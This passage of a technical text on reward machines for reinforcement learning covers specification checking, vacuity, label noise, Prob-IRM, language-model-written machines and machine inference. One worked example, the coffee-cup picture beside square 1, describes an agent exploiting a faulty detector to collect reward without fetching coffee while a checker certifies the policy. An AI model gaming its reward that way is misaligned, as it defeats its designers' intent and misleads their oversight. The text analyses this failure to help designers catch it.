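Software is better than people at considering every case. The simplest checks need only the reward machine. A search through its transitions finds states that no sequence of labels can reach, and states from which no further reward is possible. An algorithm can also decide whether any sequence satisfies a given formula. It would reject "F office ∧ G ¬office", which requires the agent to visit the office and never to visit it.

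Software can detect other mistakes only if it also has a model of the environment. Suppose the designer wants the agent never to enter the office without coffee and writes G(office → coffee). The proposition *coffee* is true only on the step when the agent picks coffee up, which happens five squares from the office. The formula is logically consistent, because a single step could in principle have both labels. But in the corridor, no run that reaches the office can satisfy it.

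A formula can also be true for an uninteresting reason. A run with no requests satisfies "every request leads to coffee", and logicians say it does so *vacuously*. To test for this, a program replaces part of the formula, for example with "false", and checks whether any possible run gets a different verdict. In the coffee formula with the missing "always", the program could replace G(office ↔ final) with "false" and no run in the corridor would get a different verdict, so the designer would learn that the condition has no effect there.

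Software can also calculate the probability that a given policy satisfies the objective, if it knows the environment's transition probabilities. It does this on the product process. If x(s, u) is the probability of success from square s in machine state u, then

x(s, u) = Σ p(s′ | s, π(s, u)) x(s′, u′),

where u′ is the next machine state, x is 1 after a delivery, and x is 0 after a breakage. Suppose the agent slips into the alcove with probability 0.02 whenever it leaves square 3. The direct route to the coffee and back leaves that square twice, so the probability of a clean delivery is 0.98², about 96%. The calculation is exact for this model. If the real floor is more slippery and the probability is 0.05, the agent succeeds only 90% of the time, and the checker has no way to know.

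A checker also cannot tell whether the designer wanted something else, but it can help the designer notice a mismatch. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), lets a user write a formula, look at example behaviours, find where they differ from what the user intended, and revise the formula. The researchers who used it to formalise dangerous traffic situations reported that it was useful even though they had backgrounds in logic, but they did not run a controlled test. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) instead use the catalogue of common misconceptions to build a tutor for LTL.

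Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for borderline cases and show them to people. This seems better than asking people to search for the cases themselves. A designer might overlook the missing "always" in the coffee formula, but would probably notice an example in which the agent stands still after a delivery and earns 1 on every step.

### The automaton is exact only about its labels

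All these checks rely on the labels being correct. A proof that the agent always gets coffee before it enters the office shows only that a detector always outputs *coffee* before *office*. The labelling function that produces these outputs is usually the hardest part of the objective to inspect.

Small error rates add up over an episode. If a detector reports coffee by mistake on 1% of steps, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false report in 100 steps is

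1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With three such detectors, the probability is about 95%. How much damage an error does depends on the machine. A false report of *coffee* moves the coffee machine from u₀ to u₁, and no later label moves it back, so the agent can earn the full reward for arriving empty-handed. A false report of *decoration* ends the episode at once. But a machine that checks on every step whether a door is open can recover as soon as the detector is right again.

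When an event is rare, a detector's high accuracy can make its reports seem more reliable than they are. Suppose coffee arrives on 1% of steps, and the detector is right 99% of the time both when coffee arrives and when it doesn't. It then reports coffee correctly on 0.99% of steps and falsely on another 0.99%, so half of its reports of coffee are wrong.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, because an agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose a picture of a coffee cup hangs beside square 1 of the corridor, and the detector reports coffee whenever the agent arrives there. The agent can step from square 2 to square 1 and then into the office, for a return of 0.9. Fetching real coffee gives a return of 0.48. The best policy for this objective therefore never brings coffee, and a checker that relies on the detector's output would confirm that the policy is certain to satisfy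 the specification.

### Keeping track when labels are unreliable

Parac and Ardon measured the effect of random label errors in an 8 by 8 grid with six coloured shapes. The agent had to visit all six shapes, red before blue and blue before green. On each step, they flipped each of five labels with a fixed probability. One agent treated the labels as correct. Another kept a *belief*, a probability for each machine state, and updated it after every step.

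| Probability of flipping a label | Episodes with a wrong machine state, labels at face value | Success, labels at face value | Success with a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The belief works because it is based partly on which labels are plausible. Every object in the grid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake. In a worked example, the detector recognises 90% of true propositions and wrongly reports 5% of false ones. If it reports only "red", the belief assigns a 94% probability to the agent not having reached a red object. If it reports both "red" and "circle", the probability that the agent has reached one is 84%.

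Parac and Ardon estimate the error rates from trajectories with correct labels, and they also need a description of which labels can occur together. A simpler belief without that description failed completely on this task once the flip probability reached 2%. The full method still worked when it assumed half the true error rate, but when it assumed twice the true rate, success at a flip probability of 5% fell from 0.52 to 0.

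*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to handle uncertain labels. As Parac and colleagues summarise them, one method treats any proposition with a probability above 0.5 as true, another updates a belief from each step's labels, a third uses a recurrent policy that ignores the labels, and a fourth uses a recurrent network to estimate the belief, which requires correct labels during training. Results can depend heavily on the choice of a fixed cut-off. When Parac and colleagues used sensors that were right 80% of the time, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent could learn nothing about the task.

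Their method, Prob-IRM, has to infer the machine from noisy labels as well as track its state. They compared it with an agent that had a correct handwritten machine, an older inference method that assumes its labels are correct, and a PPO agent with an LSTM memory that received the same noisy labels. Prob-IRM solved three tasks in the office gridworld and three in the water world, usually about as well as the agent with the handwritten machine, though it took longer to learn in the office. It had more trouble with the hardest office task when the sensor was right only 80% of the time. The older inference method did badly under noise.

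The LSTM agent failed on all three office tasks even with perfect labels. In the water world, it learned two tasks slowly and made no progress on the third. Unlike the LSTM agent, the agents with machines received shaped rewards, which greatly helped recurrent agents in Allchin's experiments. But Prob-IRM reached nearly the same final performance on the coffee task without shaping, so shaping alone doesn't explain the gap on that task. The LSTM was also small, with 32 units.

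Inferring the machine becomes much harder as tasks get longer. With sensors that were right 80% of the time, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four places and collapsed at five, because episodes without a label error became too rare to learn from.

In one test with several noisy sensors, the inferred machine did better than the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, small chances of a false report kept adding to the estimated probability that the task was over, which could end episodes early. That probability rose more slowly with the inferred machine. But the inferred machine was awkward for a reader because it partly described the sensors' faults.

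### Machines written by language models

Since people find formulas hard to write, a designer might describe the task in English and have a language model write the machine. Parac and Ardon tested this with Gemma-4-31B on 12 tasks, such as "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order." The model first chose the propositions and then wrote the machine, ten times per task. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine accepted the same sequences of up to 15 steps as an expert's machine. The other six machines were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. Software can detect such errors.

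The model's accuracy depended on the prompt. With the expert's propositions, the model was right in all 120 runs when it wrote a separate machine for each independent part of the task and a program combined them. When it had to write a single machine, it was right in only 87 runs and failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps can be done in several orders. This is a familiar problem with diagrams, which grow quickly when the order of steps doesn't matter.

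The test covers only the step from a clear sentence to a machine. Someone could still forget a condition when putting what they want into a clear sentence, and that would be just as harmful as before. The paper's trained agents used machines, propositions and plausibility rules written by experts, so their results don't depend on the model's machines.

People who delegate the writing must also check the result, which they did badly in the studies of signal temporal logic. A machine that looks reasonable and is usually correct will probably make them even more likely to approve it. The automatic examples that Hurley and colleagues propose would be especially useful for this checking.

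The same model also served as the labelling function by answering questions about images. In the grid of coloured shapes, 99.6% of its labels were right. In a simulated robot scene, 86% were right overall, but only 59% were right for "the window is fully open". Always answering "no" for that label would have been right 64% of the time, because the window was fully open in 36% of frames.

A designer can't predict an agent's success from label accuracy alone. On the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, one learning algorithm succeeded in 53% of episodes with the model's poor labels and 97% with correct ones, while another succeeded in 92% even with the model's labels.

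### Machines inferred from data

An algorithm can also infer a machine from recorded episodes, but different machines may fit the same records. Suppose that in some episodes from the corridor the agent delivered coffee and earned 1, and in the others it walked straight to the office and the episode ended with a reward of 0. A machine that rewards "coffee, then office" fits these records. So does one that gives this reward only if the agent has never entered the office without coffee. Only the first machine would reward an agent that visits the office without coffee, then fetches coffee and returns, but no recorded episode includes that sequence. An algorithm that selects the smallest machine that fits the records would choose the simpler rule, even if the designer intended the stricter one.

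Noise also makes the choice of machine depend on settings. Prob-IRM scores each candidate machine by adding its length to a penalty for every example it fails to explain, and looks for the lowest score. With small penalties, it chose machines too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably. In another test, Parac and colleagues gave every example equal weight regardless of how the episode ended. The first machine for the coffee errand would have been very easy to read, but it recorded only that the agent should avoid decorations, because an untrained agent breaks them far more often than it delivers coffee.

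Readers can learn even less from behaviour alone, since the method of Shehab and colleagues can recover only distinctions that change what the agent does. Two reward machines with the same optimal policy can also rank mistakes differently. This may not matter to a reader who wants to know how an agent will behave, but one who wants to know what its designer valued needs more evidence.

*Neural Reward Machines* instead turns the automaton into a differentiable module whose transitions are probabilities rather than fixed rules. Training can then adjust both the policy and the interpretation of raw observations. But rewards may not determine what the symbols mean. If the task is to collect coffee and mail in either order, swapping the two detectors changes none of the rewards, so a module trained on those rewards can work perfectly with the two names reversed.

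When training also adjusts the transitions, rounding their probabilities to draw a readable diagram can hide important behaviour. Suppose a module has a 1% chance of moving from "no coffee" to "has coffee" on each step when nothing happens. The rounded diagram shows it staying in "no coffee", but over 100 such steps it has a 63% chance of moving. A detector that falsely reported coffee on 1% of steps would cause the same error.

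### Reward code and learned reward models

A reward machine is not obviously easier to read than a short reward program. The two versions of the coffee errand contain the same information, and many more people can read code than temporal logic. Neither Siu and colleagues nor Hurley and colleagues included program code among their formats. The machine's advantage is clearer when software does the checking. A checker can always analyse a reward machine, or a program with a few flags, but it may never finish on code that uses unbounded counters or calls other software.

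A learned reward model, such as a neural network that scores whole trajectories, is much harder to read than an automaton because it has no named states. People mostly have to check it by trying examples and looking at the scores. It can also misclassify events, as a labelling function can, but it has no separate parts for detecting events and tracking what has happened so far in the task.

Parac and Ardon offer some evidence that separating the two helps. They compared their method with agents whose rewards came from asking the vision-language model about the whole task. When the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, those agents succeeded in at most 31% of episodes, while agents with a reward machine always succeeded. The comparison favours the reward machine because an expert supplied it, while the baselines had only a sentence describing the task.

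A smaller test isolates the role of memory. Researchers gave the model shuffled images from successful attempts to reach a triangle and then a circle, and had it estimate how far along the task each image was. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers split each attempt at the moment the agent reached the triangle. For a task that needed no memory, reaching either a red object or a triangle, breaking up the question made almost no difference.

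Separate propositions also make faults easier to find than a single score for the whole task, which would show only that something was wrong. When the robot struggled to close and lock the drawer and window, the researchers could check each label's accuracy and trace the problem to the detectors for an open drawer and an open window.
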